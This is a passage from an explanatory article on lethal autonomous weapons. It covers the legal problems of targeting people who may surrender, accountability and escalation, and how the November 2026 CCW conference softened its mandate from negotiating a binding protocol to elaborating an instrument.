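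The usual reply is that a commander can make the judgements before launch. An officer who sends a drone against warships in a naval port, or tanks in an evacuated strip of land, already knows that the targets are military and that few civilians are nearby. This works for objects that stay military throughout the drone's search.

It does not work for people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones whose pilots saw them and guided them into captivity. If anyone had raised his hands to the ten drones near Chasiv Yar, no pilot would have seen him. Article 36 (2025), a British campaign group named after the weapons-review rule, argues that weapons aimed at people need separate attention for reasons like this. It also warns that biases in a system's design could lead to discrimination against particular groups.

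Some critics would object to targeting software even if it never made a mistake. One academic called the 2024 test a theft of human dignity. But soldiers who fire artillery at map coordinates show their victims no more respect, so critics who make this argument need to explain why it is worse for software to select the target. The objection about surrender has a clearer basis in existing law.

### Who is responsible

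Convicting someone of a war crime usually requires proof of what that person intended or knew. If software picks a target that nobody foresaw, there may be no one who had the required intent or knowledge. Mako asks whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state would then be accountable.

In both known cases, the gap in responsibility is smaller than this suggests. A commander who sends out drones to destroy everything in an area knows what they are supposed to do. Somebody also chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target. The state remains responsible for its forces whatever any one soldier intended. Responsibility is harder to assign when a crew properly uses a well-tested weapon and it still attacks something nobody could have expected.

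Investigators may also struggle to prove what happened. Mako warns that a weapon without a data link leaves no operator logs or video, as in the Chasiv Yar test. But in Zaporizhzhia, the unencrypted module gave investigators pictures of the route and a list of intended targets, which is probably more than they would have learned from the wreck of a piloted drone. Russia could deny them this evidence by encrypting the modules.

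Mako also fears that weapons attacking at machine speed could escalate a crisis before leaders can stop it. He compares this to a "flash crash", a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading makes worse. The danger is smaller in Ukraine, where the two armies already fight every day, than on a peaceful border, where an autonomous interceptor that hit a crewed aircraft might start a conflict.

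### Twelve years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They set up an expert group in 2016 after three years of informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision.

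In 2023 the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the mandate "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text.

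Progress was slow, with 30 days of formal group meetings in three years. The CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. In March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", Al-Monitor (2026) reported. In den Bosch said then that governments would realistically miss UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement.

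On 4 September the group agreed on its final report. The Dutch foreign minister presented it as an agreement among 128 countries, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. An automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records In den Bosch saying that the report described what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, confirmed that humanitarian law applies, required human judgement and control, and covered accountability. The report also required that users be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, a requirement Article 36 had found missing from the draft in early 2025.

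The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and works in war zones, had called an earlier draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations, according to an ICRC working paper. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced through large last-minute changes that removed important paragraphs. The ICRC therefore approved a stronger text than the group adopted.

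### What governments wanted

Russia said at the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new limits. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. A state could then claim that a drone was under human control because an officer had chosen the city it flew to.

The United States preferred voluntary rules to a treaty, according to the legal news site Jurist. Mako suggests that major military powers resist binding rules because they want to keep their freedom of action and military advantage. China said it supported developing rules by consensus within the convention, and Britain wanted a mandate with broad support. Neither country called for a treaty in those statements.

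Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporting states by the middle of the November conference, but Jurist notes that this includes states merely open to negotiating.

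Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

According to Mako, Ukraine takes part in the talks and has supported resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. The treaty's supporters use the same language, but Ukraine is at war and so has strong reasons to want more autonomy in its weapons.

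### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate changed over the week. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings.

| Time | Proposal | What it would have settled |
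|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty and a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Nothing, with both versions still possible |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to "specify" and "codify" existing law | A protocol with few new rules |
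| Friday night | Several versions, ending with an instrument that has "binding and non-binding elements" | A text that binds states only in part |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Some limits on the weapons, of unknown legal force |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Neither the content nor the legal force |

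Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening earlier versions, but his account of the last hours describes only Russian objections.

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

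The new mandate goes a little further than the old one because the group must now write an instrument, not just a list of elements. But Russia or the United States can still block the text, and can block it again when states decide whether to make it binding.

### Ways around the veto

The convention's members can start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8, which Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to before the conference, a majority of members can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. That takes 65 of the 128 members, and in August the campaign counted 66 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. But some of them might not want to override Russia and the United States. That conference would also have to adopt the protocol, and states adopted the original convention by consensus.

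The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no country has a veto there. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three, with Russia voting against. The resolution led to a separate round of consultations in New York. The Assembly had already used a vote to adopt a blocked treaty in 2013, when it passed the Arms Trade Treaty after Iran, North Korea and Syria had prevented a consensus.

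Willing states could also negotiate a treaty on their own. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions this way, after CCW members had failed to agree on a ban. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty, and Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive.

Such treaties can influence countries that stay outside them, but members may leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Ukraine moved to stop applying it. Ukraine would be unlikely to give up a useful autonomous weapon while Russia kept using one. It might accept a narrower treaty banning only weapons that choose people as targets, because that would still allow its interceptors and anti-tank drones and would be close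 to the rule it says it already follows.
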